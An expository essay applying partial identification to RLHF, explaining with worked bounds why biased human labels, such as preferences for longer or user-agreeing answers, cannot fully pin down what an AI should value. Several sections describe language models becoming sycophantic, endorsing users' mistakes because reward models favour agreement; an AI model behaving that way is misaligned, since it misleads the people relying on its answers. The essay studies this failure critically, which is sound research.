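# Partial identification: what biased human labels can and cannot teach an AI about values

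## Partial identification and biased labels: the basic ideas

Partial identification is a branch of statistics for questions that the available data cannot settle completely. Researchers combine the data with plausible assumptions and report every answer that remains possible. The result is often a range, such as "between 72% and 92%", where a conventional analysis would give a single figure. Economists developed most of the theory to deal with surveys that some people do not answer and policies whose effects cannot be fully observed.

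A similar difficulty arises when developers train AI systems on human judgements of their outputs, because some of the errors in those judgements are systematic. For instance, people tend to prefer longer answers and answers that agree with whoever asked. Collecting more judgements of the same kind repeats these errors. But the judgements still carry information, and partial identification is a way to work out how much.

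### From labels to behaviour

A labeler is a person whose judgements of AI outputs a developer uses for training or evaluation. Sometimes the labeler gives an approval judgement, marking a single output acceptable or unacceptable. For language models, the labeler more often makes a pairwise comparison, picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the labeler prefers that answer. Comparisons are appealing largely because picking the better answer is much easier than writing an ideal one.

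Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI on such choices. The developer first fits a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, so that the answers labelers preferred tend to get higher numbers. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the AI's policy, meaning its rule for acting, toward answers with high reward. For a language model, the policy is the probability of each possible answer to each prompt. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the reward model is imperfect and a policy that drifts too far can get high reward for bad answers. A newer method, direct preference optimization, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues note that this method keeps the same assumption about how labelers choose.

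That assumption is usually the logistic choice model, which also goes by the names Boltzmann and, for pairs, Bradley-Terry. It gives the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) is the value of answer A, and β measures how reliably the labeler's choices follow value. At β = 0, the labeler picks each answer half the time. When β is large, the labeler almost always picks the better answer. With β = 1, the usual setting, the labeler picks an answer one unit better about 73% of the time and an answer two units better about 88% of the time.

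Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a model where each option has a true value, and the labeler perceives that value plus a random error and picks the option that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the model gives the logistic formula.

This assumes a lot. Every answer must have a value on one common scale. The chance of a mistake must depend only on the gap in value, not on an answer's length, its tone, or whether the labeler could check it. Adding another option must not change the odds of choosing A over B. And if the developer pools labels from many people, as developers normally do, all of them must share the same values and the same reliability. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that pooling people who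 disagree produces a score that depends on an aggregation rule, even if nobody deliberately chose one, rather than a neutral "human preference".

The most important consequence for biased labels is that, for any β above zero, the better answer wins more than half of its comparisons. The model therefore cannot represent a labeler who reliably prefers the worse answer in some class of cases. Where such labelers exist, a developer who fits the model to their labels will conclude that the worse answer is better.

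Even if the formula is exactly right, comparisons do not fully determine rewards. Adding ten to every answer's reward changes no choice probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Doubling all rewards while halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires knowing some reward function in advance. These ambiguities are mostly harmless because they do not affect which answer ranks first, but biased labels create ambiguities that do.

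### Identified sets, bounds and width

The target is the true quantity that somebody wants to learn, such as the share of an AI's outputs that are really acceptable. The identified set contains every value of the target that is compatible with the assumptions and unlimited data. If the set contains only one value, the target is point identified. In reward learning, where the target is a reward function, the identified set is called the "feasible set", as in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025).

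When the identified set is an interval, its ends are the lower and upper bounds. The bounds are sharp if the data and the assumptions justify no narrower ones. Sharpness can be hard to prove, and Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, use "identified set" more loosely, for any set that provably contains the target, even if a better argument could narrow it. They would sometimes prefer a set that isn't sharp, under assumptions a researcher believes, to a sharp one under assumptions that fit those beliefs less well. That seems right, but it means readers have to check whether a published bound is sharp.

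The width of an interval is the distance between its bounds, and it is a different thing from sampling error. As an illustration, suppose that a developer draws 10,000 outputs at random and labelers approve 90% of them. The standard error, which measures how far the figure would typically move from one random sample to another, is

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 10{,}000} = 0.003$$

So the approval rate over all outputs is very probably within 0.006 of 0.90. With a million labels the standard error falls to 0.0003.

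Now suppose that up to 5% of the labels may be wrong, in unknown ways. If the full 5% are wrong and all of them are undeserved approvals, the true share of acceptable outputs is about 0.85. If they are all undeserved rejections, it is about 0.95. This range is 0.10 wide whether there are ten thousand labels or a million. The tiny standard error was correct for the share of outputs that labelers approve, but the developer wanted to know the share that is acceptable.

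Economists have distinguished statistical imprecision from identification problems since 1949, when Tjalling Koopmans proposed a thought experiment that asks what would remain unknown if we knew the entire probability distribution of the observations. Charles Manski, who did most to build the modern theory, made the same distinction in his *Acceptance speech* (2026) for a Frontiers of Knowledge award. He said that researchers routinely report statistical imprecision, which vanishes in large samples, but that weak data can rule out precise predictions however large the sample. Only better data or further assumptions will then narrow the range of possible predictions.

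### The simplest bound: judgements that are missing

The simplest case is one in which some labels are missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) uses a running example from Manski's 1989 work on homelessness. Researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and try to find them again six months later. They want to know what share of the whole group now has a home, but they cannot find everyone.

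Put AI outputs in place of people and the algebra carries over unchanged. Suppose that labelers cannot judge a share u of the outputs, perhaps because the work is too long or too technical. Among the outputs they can judge, a share a is acceptable, and for the moment these judgements are all correct. Let m stand for the acceptable share among the outputs that nobody could judge. The true share p over all outputs is then a weighted average:

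$$p = (1-u)\,a + u\,m$$

More labels pin down a and u as precisely as anyone likes, and reveal nothing whatever about m. But m is a share, so it lies between 0 and 1. Substituting those two extremes gives

$$(1-u)\,a \;\le\; p \;\le\; (1-u)\,a + u$$

The interval has width u, the share of cases without a judgement. Molinari proves that the bounds are sharp, because the data are consistent with all the unjudged outputs being bad and also with all of them being good.

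If u = 0.2 and a = 0.9, the lower bound is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the upper bound is 0.92. A developer who reported only the 90% approval rate would be giving a figure near the top of the possible range. Depending on the unjudged outputs, the true share could be up to 18 points lower than that but at most 2 points higher.

To get 0.90, the developer must assume that the unjudged outputs are acceptable just as often as the judged ones (m = a). Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". The observed data cannot refute it, because it concerns only the cases without data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) concludes that such assumptions are rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. They look especially doubtful for AI outputs, since the cases a labeler cannot judge are likely to be the difficult ones, where the AI may well do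 worse too.

Assumptions weaker than m = a can also narrow the range, though each one has to be defended. Somebody who thinks the unjudged outputs are no better than the judged ones can cap m at 0.9, which gives a range of 0.72 to 0.90. If they are also confident that at least half of the unjudged outputs are acceptable, the range narrows to 0.82 to 0.90.

### Random error and bias

A wrong label is harder to detect than a missing judgement because it looks just like a right one. How much damage wrong labels do depends on the pattern of the errors.

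A tired labeler who picks the worse answer in three comparisons out of ten, whatever the subject, is making random errors. The better answer still wins 70% of the time, so with enough comparisons the ranking will be correct. Developers can also include some carelessness in their model of labelers. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2017 system that assumed labelers answer completely at random in 10% of cases. Biased errors, however, tend in one direction or cluster on certain cases, so they do not average out.

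Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to endorse a user's mistaken belief, is the best-studied example. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can take any shape. They prove that, if the labelers' choices fit the choice model, the learned reward favours agreeing answers on average exactly when the labelers' choices favour them in average log-odds, so unlimited data reproduce the labelers' tilt toward agreement in full.

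Experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest that the problem is common. For each of a set of questions containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates made the AI more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. They tested reward models, not labelers, so these results alone don't show where the bias came from. But they also cite evidence that people prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness.

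An invented example shows why this is an identification problem. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 unit more than a flattering one, but labelers unwittingly add 1.5 units for flattery. With β = 1, the logistic formula has them choosing the flattering answer about 62% of the time. Now suppose labelers have no bias and the flattering answer is in fact better by 0.5 units. They again choose it about 62% of the time, so the comparisons are the same in both cases even though the right policies are opposite.

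A developer also can't simply delete whatever looks like bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes human preferences as systematically confounded by answer length, and RLHF as greatly amplifying a slight skew toward longer answers. But it also reports earlier attempts to remove length from the reward that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where labelers favoured the longer response. People sometimes want a longer answer because it is better. Checking labelers against one another may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) observes that labelers who share working conditions may share the resulting errors.

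### What assumptions buy, and what they cost

Researchers derived bounds long before the term "partial identification" became common in the early 2000s. In 1934, the economist Ragnar Frisch derived bounds for the slope of a regression line when the explanatory variable contains measurement error, and Molinari traces similar work back to Corrado Gini in 1921. Manski's papers of 1989 and 1990 began the systematic research programme. The approach is now mainstream in econometrics, but according to Manski it remains at the fringe of statistics and computer science.

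Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that the more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. With the same data, stronger assumptions yield stronger conclusions, and Manski notes that sufficiently strong assumptions yield certainty. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians, taken separately, bound the probability of patient survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the patients of all three have the same chance of surviving, the true probability must lie in all three intervals, which leaves 0.5 to 0.6. The range is narrower only because of this assumption, since the data haven't changed, and it may be wrong if one clinician takes the sickest patients.

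The "law" is a caution, and it gives no way to measure credibility. Manski concedes that the concept may defy deep definition, since the Oxford English Dictionary's definitions led him in a circle from "credible" to "believable" and back. Two researchers can accept the principle and still disagree about whether m ≤ a is a reasonable assumption.

A more practical complaint is that bounds that avoid doubtful assumptions are often too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, played the idea down in 1977 for this reason. Manski answers that a wide range reflects a real limit on knowledge, and that choosing an assumption because it produces a tidy number does not remove the limit. This is persuasive, but it leaves open how anyone should act on a wide range, which is a question for decision theory. Molinari describes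 a working method that starts from the data with almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each one shrinks the set.

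## What labels show when nothing is assumed about the labelers

Suppose a developer drops every assumption about how labelers choose, including the logistic model and any guess about the direction of their bias. The developer has unlimited labels and asks which values are consistent with them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what a person does and tries to infer the reward function behind it. They argue that every reward function is compatible with the observed behavior if nothing is assumed about how the person chooses. Picking one of two answers is also behavior, so the argument applies to labels.

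### One behaviour, many explanations

The argument starts from a premise that is hard to dispute. What people do depends both on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever does the turning, including a person's skill, carelessness and biases. In their notation, a reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. A planner p is a function that takes R as its input and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if

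$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer knows π completely. The observer could therefore predict the person's choice in any situation, including ones that have never come up, and would learn nothing more by watching the person for longer.

The observer still cannot work out R. Any reward function forms a compatible pair with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly describe the proof as trivial. The interesting question is whether some reasonable requirement would exclude such planners.

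If a labeler always picks the reassuring answer to a medical question over the blunt one, there are competing explanations for those choices.

| Reading | What the labeler wants | How the labeler chooses | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Reassurance | Picks the answer that best serves the want | Reassure |
| Anti-rational | Bluntness | Picks the answer that worst serves the want | Be blunt |
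| Indifferent | Could be anything | Picks the reassuring answer regardless | Unknown |

Most people would suggest a less extreme account, such as a labeler who wants accurate information but finds a kind tone hard to resist. All these accounts predict the same choices on these questions and any others like them.

Looking inside the labeler's head would not obviously help either. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, describes a simple machine that presses button 0 until an outsider presses a button marked X, then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. The machine might want to press button 0, with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press button 1, with X freeing it from a social obligation. Or X might change which button it enjoys pressing. Someone who has read the whole program can still defend any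 of these interpretations.

This ambiguity is worse than the ones that reward learning usually has to deal with. Some of those are harmless, such as whether ten has been added to every reward. Others arise because the observer has seen the person in only one environment, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that if the person acts optimally, seeing them in enough other environments resolves these. More environments do not help here, and the loss from a mistake can be very large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues about learning from corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy an AI follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

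### Simplicity does not pick out the reasonable pair

A natural objection is that an anti-rational labeler is absurd. Scientists can always invent strange theories that fit their data, so they normally prefer simple theories. The same preference might pick out the sensible account of a labeler.

Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to this reply. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, the most general formal version of Occam's razor they know of. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a few extra lines to apply the planner to the reward and produce π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. But a few extra lines can also turn a program for π into a program for any of the degenerate readings. The rational reading combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0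 for anything else with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Negating both the planner and the reward gives the anti-rational reading. The indifferent reading combines a planner that always returns π with a reward that is always zero. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

The argument also shows that a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish the correct account of a labeler from one that attributes the opposite values to them. Suppose that a planner p and a reward function R correctly describe the labeler, including their biases. Negating R, and changing p so that it treats every reward function as its negative, gives a new pair that predicts exactly the same behaviour. The new pair is longer by only about two minus signs.

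These results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character program and every other pair needs a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic operations, like adding a minus sign, have short programs. That seems fair, since designing such a language would require already knowing the correct pair.

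The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It argues that a sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to shift what people will pay, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair has to include the size of that difference. The paper adds that judgements about what counts as rational differ between cultures, and can change in one person with the order of the questions. As weaker evidence, it notes that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror-image pair still leaves the right policy open.

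People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Behaviour alone cannot support these judgements, so people must share some assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Until somebody adds such an assumption, the identified set for a labeler's values contains every reward function. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, complains that people misread his paper with Mindermann as either an irrelevant curiosity or a claim that nobody can know anything.

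### Two worlds with the same labels

Strange planners are not needed to produce the problem. An ordinary bias is enough, as in the earlier example of the flattering answer.

Suppose a certain kind of question has two answers, A and B. In world 1, answer A is better and labelers favour it 60% of the time. In world 2, answer B is better, but labelers still favour A 60% of the time, perhaps because A is longer or more flattering. So 40% of the labels are wrong in world 1 and 60% in world 2, and neither error rate would be surprising for a hard question.

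If a developer collects n independent labels, the probability that exactly k of them favour A is

$$\binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{\,n-k}$$

in both worlds. Every possible dataset is exactly as likely in world 1 as in world 2, so no dataset is evidence for either. A developer who thought the worlds equally likely beforehand should think so after a million labels.

Let Δ be the loss from giving the worse answer. Any method that uses only the labels chooses A with some probability q, which is the same in both worlds because the labels are. The expected loss is (1 − q)Δ in world 1 and qΔ in world 2. These add up to Δ, so at least one is Δ/2 or more, however many labels the developer collects. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of Δ/2 in both worlds, so no method has a lower worst-case expected loss.

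The logistic model from the previous section shows how large the set of possibilities is. Let d be the true difference in value between A and B, and let b be the extra pull that A exerts on labelers for reasons unrelated to value. With β = 1, a 60% share for A means that

$$d + b = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$$

The labels determine only the sum d + b. That sum is 0.405 if d = 0.405 and there is no bias (world 1), or if d = −0.405 and the bias b is 0.81 (world 2). In fact, d could be any number, positive or negative, because some value of b will always bring the sum to 0.405.

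### A loss that shrinks and a loss that does not

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies a similar pair of worlds and reaches what looks like a more hopeful answer. Labelers are biased on a share α of all cases. On those cases, one action is better in the first world and another in the second. In the latest version of the paper, a learner who asks n questions must expect, in at least one of the worlds, a loss of at least

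$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa}$$

Here γ measures how much is at stake between the two actions, and κ caps the information one label on a biased case can carry about which world is real. With α = 0.05 and κ = 0.08, the lower bound falls from 0.25γ to below 0.005γ after 1,000 questions. This leaves open the possibility that a learner that asks enough questions will succeed, but it doesn't prove that the loss itself shrinks.

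Whether that possibility is real depends on how the labels change between the worlds. In an earlier version of the paper, labelers lean toward the worse action in both worlds. Suppose they pick the better action only 40% of the time. Then 40% of the labels favour A when A is better, and 60% do when B is better. With that difference, about a hundred labels on biased cases would identify the right world roughly 98% of the time. If 5% of cases are biased, collecting that many takes about 2,000 questions. The learner must also know that these labelers are wrong more often than right, so that it can do the opposite of what they recommend.

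The latest version sets the labels up differently. Labelers favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. With ε = 0.1, this is the two-world example above, where 60% of labels favour A when A is better and only 40% favour B when B is better, so 60% favour A in both worlds. Because the reward and the bias flip together, their effects on the labels cancel out, and a label carries no information about which world is real. κ can therefore be set to zero, and the bound stays at γ/4 for every n. The formula with a positive κ is still true as a lower bound, but it is far too low for this construction, and its exponential decay is misleading.

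Gaikwad's remedy is a calibration oracle, an idealised device that flags the cases where labels are biased without revealing the right action. The learner can direct its questions to the flagged cases. The earlier version gives a proof that a number of questions proportional to 1/(α(γ − ε)²), times a logarithmic factor, is enough if γ is larger than ε. In the proof, the learner repeats a question on a flagged case and follows the average answer. This works for numerical ratings, because the bias in this set-up only pulls them toward the middle of the scale. It doesn't work for comparisons, because most labelers in the set-up favour the worse action, so a learner that followed the majority would choose wrongly.

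In the two-world example, the flag appears on the same questions in both worlds. A learner who sees it knows that the 60% majority for A is suspect but not whether to follow it or reverse it. To choose, the learner must also know the direction of the bias. The flag is still useful because it marks the cases where the learner should stop relying on these labels and consult somebody better. An appendix to Gaikwad's paper sketches such a rule, in which the learner incurs a penalty for passing ambiguous cases to a human. The human's judgement then supplies the direction, much as an audit would, but it has to be more trustworthy than the original labels.

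### Networks that outperform their labelers

One objection is that networks trained on flawed labels are often more accurate than the labels. If labels leave so much undetermined, where does the extra accuracy come from?

The best-known evidence comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. For each task, they trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

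$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the student 75% and the correctly trained large model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 students with supervisors at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, predicting the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, where students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the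 largest student and smallest supervisor, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The models are old, but later work has confirmed the effect in other settings. It does not contradict the two-world example. The labels are the same in both worlds, so a student that learns only from them, with the same starting point and random seed, will end up the same in both. If it picks B against the majority of its labels, it will outperform the labelers in world 2 and do worse than them in world 1. So when a student outperforms its labelers, the labels alone cannot explain it, and something about the student or its training must suit the world it is in.

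Burns and colleagues write that, with unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Their students had limited data and only a few passes through it. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point would have added 15 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered. But finding that point took correct labels, so someone with only flawed labels can't use this method.

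### What does the narrowing

Theorists have since proposed several explanations, and each assumes something about the student or the target. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three assumptions that earlier theories rely on: the student can represent more than the teacher can, its training penalises complicated functions more heavily than the teacher's or in a different way, or training stops before the student has learned the teacher's errors. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for simple models that a student can beat its teacher if its penalty is better aligned with the target. This condition is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on the target, which the developer is still trying to learn.

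The student's gains over the teacher can be large when the conditions hold. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse two-layer networks in which only the last layer is trained and wider networks are stronger. For one especially regular kind of target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to about a quarter. They also find combinations of target and stopping time for which the student does not improve on the teacher.

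Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, offer the clearest account of what the student contributes. In their main model, the student can represent some patterns and not others. When it learns from a supervisor's labels, it keeps the part that it can represent and drops the rest, whether that part is true or false. Write f for the truth, e for the supervisor's error, and Q for the operation that picks out the part beyond the student's reach. The improvement in mean squared error from supervisor to student is then

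$$\text{gain} = \lVert Qe \rVert^2 - \lVert Qf \rVert^2$$

In words, the gain is the amount of error that the student drops minus the amount of truth that it drops.

Li and Cai build a two-world example on this. There are three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v. The student cannot represent v, so it learns 2u + z. In the first world, the truth is ½u + v. The supervisor's v term is correct, so dropping it raises the mean squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. In the second world, the truth is −½u − v. The supervisor's v term has the wrong sign, so dropping it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The inputs, the labels and the student are identical in both worlds. Li and Cai prove that without any correct labels, every method of predicting whether the student improves will be wrong at least half the time in one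 of the worlds.

Citing Manski, they then derive a sharp identified set for the gain under the explicit assumption that the part of the truth beyond the student's reach has a size of at most ρ. In the example, the part of the labels that the student drops is v, which has size 1, so the gain must lie between 1 − 2ρ and 1 + 2ρ. With ρ = 1, the range runs from −1 to 3, and its ends correspond to the two worlds just described. With ρ below ½, the whole range is above zero, so the student certainly improves. The conclusion depends on ρ, which the labels contain no information about.

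The model covers only linear learners and squared error, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. But it raises a concern about very capable students. The formula gives a gain near zero for a network that can represent almost any pattern, because such a network keeps almost everything in the labels, including the labelers' mistakes.

The student's prior knowledge is another possible source of improvement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. This makes sense if the two are right about different things. The experiments covered 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Li and Cai cite the work as evidence that gains depend on both accuracy and how well the supervisor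 and student complement each other. This explanation also assumes that the student's prior knowledge is right often enough where the two disagree.

### Errors that a network can learn

The favourable results mostly concern errors that a student has some difficulty copying. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to imitate. This is encouraging, but the supervisors were small language models, whose mistakes may look almost arbitrary to a large one. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors could be different, and that a student could learn to copy systematic errors if these are easy to learn. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably have a good internal representation of how people judge things, so it may easily imitate a biased human.

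Some evidence on systematic errors comes from work on misleading correlations, such as when a classifier learns to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, compare the share of unusual cases, such as cows in the desert, in the teacher's training data and in the data that the teacher labels for the student. In their model, a student with enough labels always outperforms the teacher if the two shares are equal. If they differ, the student can fail to outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows. Experiments with 10 teacher–student pairs on several image benchmarks support the theory. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident helped considerably. But the teacher in their model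 learned from true values plus random noise, so even the favourable case depends on someone having supplied unbiased labels.

Neural networks tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that this explains why students correct some errors. If the truth is simpler for the network to represent than the truth plus scattered mistakes, the network learns the truth first. They add that the same tendency makes sycophancy harder to correct. "Agree with the user" is a very simple rule that predicts a great many labels. Relying on the preference for simple functions therefore requires an assumption about labelers as well as networks, namely that the labelers' errors are messy and don't follow an easy rule.

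Harris and colleagues ran two small experiments that show both the problem and a partial remedy. In one, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political answers written from four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. An AI grader rated the original model even-handed 82% of the time, but only about 50% after ordinary training on the slanted answers. When each training prompt named the slant of its answer and the test prompts asked for an unbiased one, the rate was about 65%. Harris and colleagues caution that the grader and the model that wrote the training answers come from the same family, which may have influenced the scores.

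The other experiment involved one-digit addition. A user proposes a sum, and the model must say whether it is correct. The model received a reward of 1 for pointing out a mistake and between 0.5 and 1.5, varying by prompt, for agreeing with one. If those amounts are evenly spread, both responses receive the same average reward, so ordinary training gives the model little incentive to become less sycophantic. After such training, the model accepted wrong sums about 48% of the time, almost the same as before. When the prompts also stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the test prompts described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the rate fell to about 22% on average, although three of the nine runs failed to improve. The numbers in those prompts specified the direction and size of the reward's bias, which the experimenters could supply because they had created the bias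 themselves.

That leaves pretraining as a source of information about the labelers. It clearly helps on factual questions, since a model that has read a lot of chemistry has evidence that a confused labeler lacks. Values are harder, because what people write about their values is itself human behaviour, and Armstrong argues that the planner problem applies to it too. A program could explain everything people have written as moves in a game, like a dishonest politician's speeches, without treating any of it as a sincere report of what they want. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", would be enough for the program to read the rest of human literature as people do. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so entangled that the program makes serious mistakes as soon as it moves beyond the examples.

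The weak-to-strong experiments give little evidence about which scenario is closer to the truth, because in the reward-modelling task Burns and colleagues used people's own comparisons as the correct answers. A student model that recovered the entire performance gap would be very good at predicting which answer people pick, including when they pick the worse one.

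## Bounds from a limit on how often labels are wrong

If labelers may err in any way, their labels rule out no values. The simplest remedy is to assume a limit on how many labels are wrong, without saying which ones or why. This limit bounds the share of an AI's outputs that are acceptable, which developers often need to know, but it won't reveal what a labeler wants.

### One cap on all errors

Let q be the share of outputs that labelers approve and p the share that is really acceptable. The two differ because labelers approve some bad outputs, a share f of the total, and reject some good ones, a share g:

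$$p = q - f + g$$

An error cap c says that f + g is at most c, so p and q differ by at most c. Since p is a share, it must also lie between 0 and 1:

$$\max(0,\; q-c) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min(1,\; q+c)$$

With q = 0.90 and c = 0.05, this gives the earlier range of 0.85 to 0.95. The bounds are sharp because labelers could reach the 5% cap entirely through undeserved approvals, or entirely through undeserved rejections, and still approve 90% of outputs.

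Horowitz and Manski (1992) prove this result for data of any kind, including ratings, in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*. If at most 5% of ratings are wrong, the median true rating lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the reported ratings. The average is more sensitive to errors, which can shift it by up to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and by any amount on a scale with no minimum or maximum.

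The range depends on the cap, so the 5% needs justification. Horowitz and Manski quote a robust statistics textbook's estimate that gross errors make up 1–10% of routine data. A cap of 1% would give a range of 0.89 to 0.91, and a cap of 10% a range of 0.80 to 1. The error rate may be higher in preference data. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of human preferences, are noise. With a 25% cap on errors in approval judgements, the range would be 0.65 to 1. If the real error rate is above the cap, the true value can lie outside the range, and we could not detect this from the approval rate alone.

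The range shrinks if the developer knows something about where the errors fall. Suppose a software fault overwrites a random 5% of the labels, striking good and bad outputs alike. Horowitz and Manski call such data contaminated. The other 95% of the labels are correct and form a fair sample. If the overwritten labels are all approvals, the correct ones contain 0.85 approvals out of 0.95. If they are all rejections, the correct ones contain 0.90 out of 0.95. The bounds are therefore

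$$\frac{q-c}{1-c} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-c}$$

or about 0.895 to 0.947, roughly half the earlier width. The lower bound rises most because an overwritten label can be right by accident. When most outputs are good, a meaningless approval usually is. At the lower bound, only about 0.5% of all labels are actually wrong.

Biased labelers don't fit this description because they err more often on flattering or long outputs. A developer who applied the contamination bounds to their labels could report that at least 89.5% of outputs are acceptable when only 85% are.

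Knowing the direction of the errors also narrows the range. Code reviewers might overlook faults but never invent them, perhaps because they have to demonstrate each fault they report. Then g = 0, and the true share of good code is between 0.85 and the raw approval rate of 0.90. If the reviewers do sometimes reject good code, the true share could be above 0.90, but that matters little to someone who mainly wants to avoid overestimating quality.

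### Separate error rates for good and bad outputs

A single cap treats all errors alike, although labelers may be much better at recognising good outputs than bad ones. Let a be the chance that a labeler approves a bad output, and b the chance that a labeler rejects a good one. The approval rate combines the good outputs that labelers accept with the bad ones they let through:

$$q = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

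Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease counts that rely on imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

With q = 0.90, a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, the true share is 0.60/0.68, or 0.88, so the raw approval rate is a little too high. Lee and colleagues show that the direction of this error depends on p itself. With these error rates, the raw rate is too high when the true share is below about 0.94 and too low when it is above that. These labelers are right about 95% of the time even though they approve three in ten bad outputs, because bad outputs are rare enough that mistakes about them barely affect overall accuracy.

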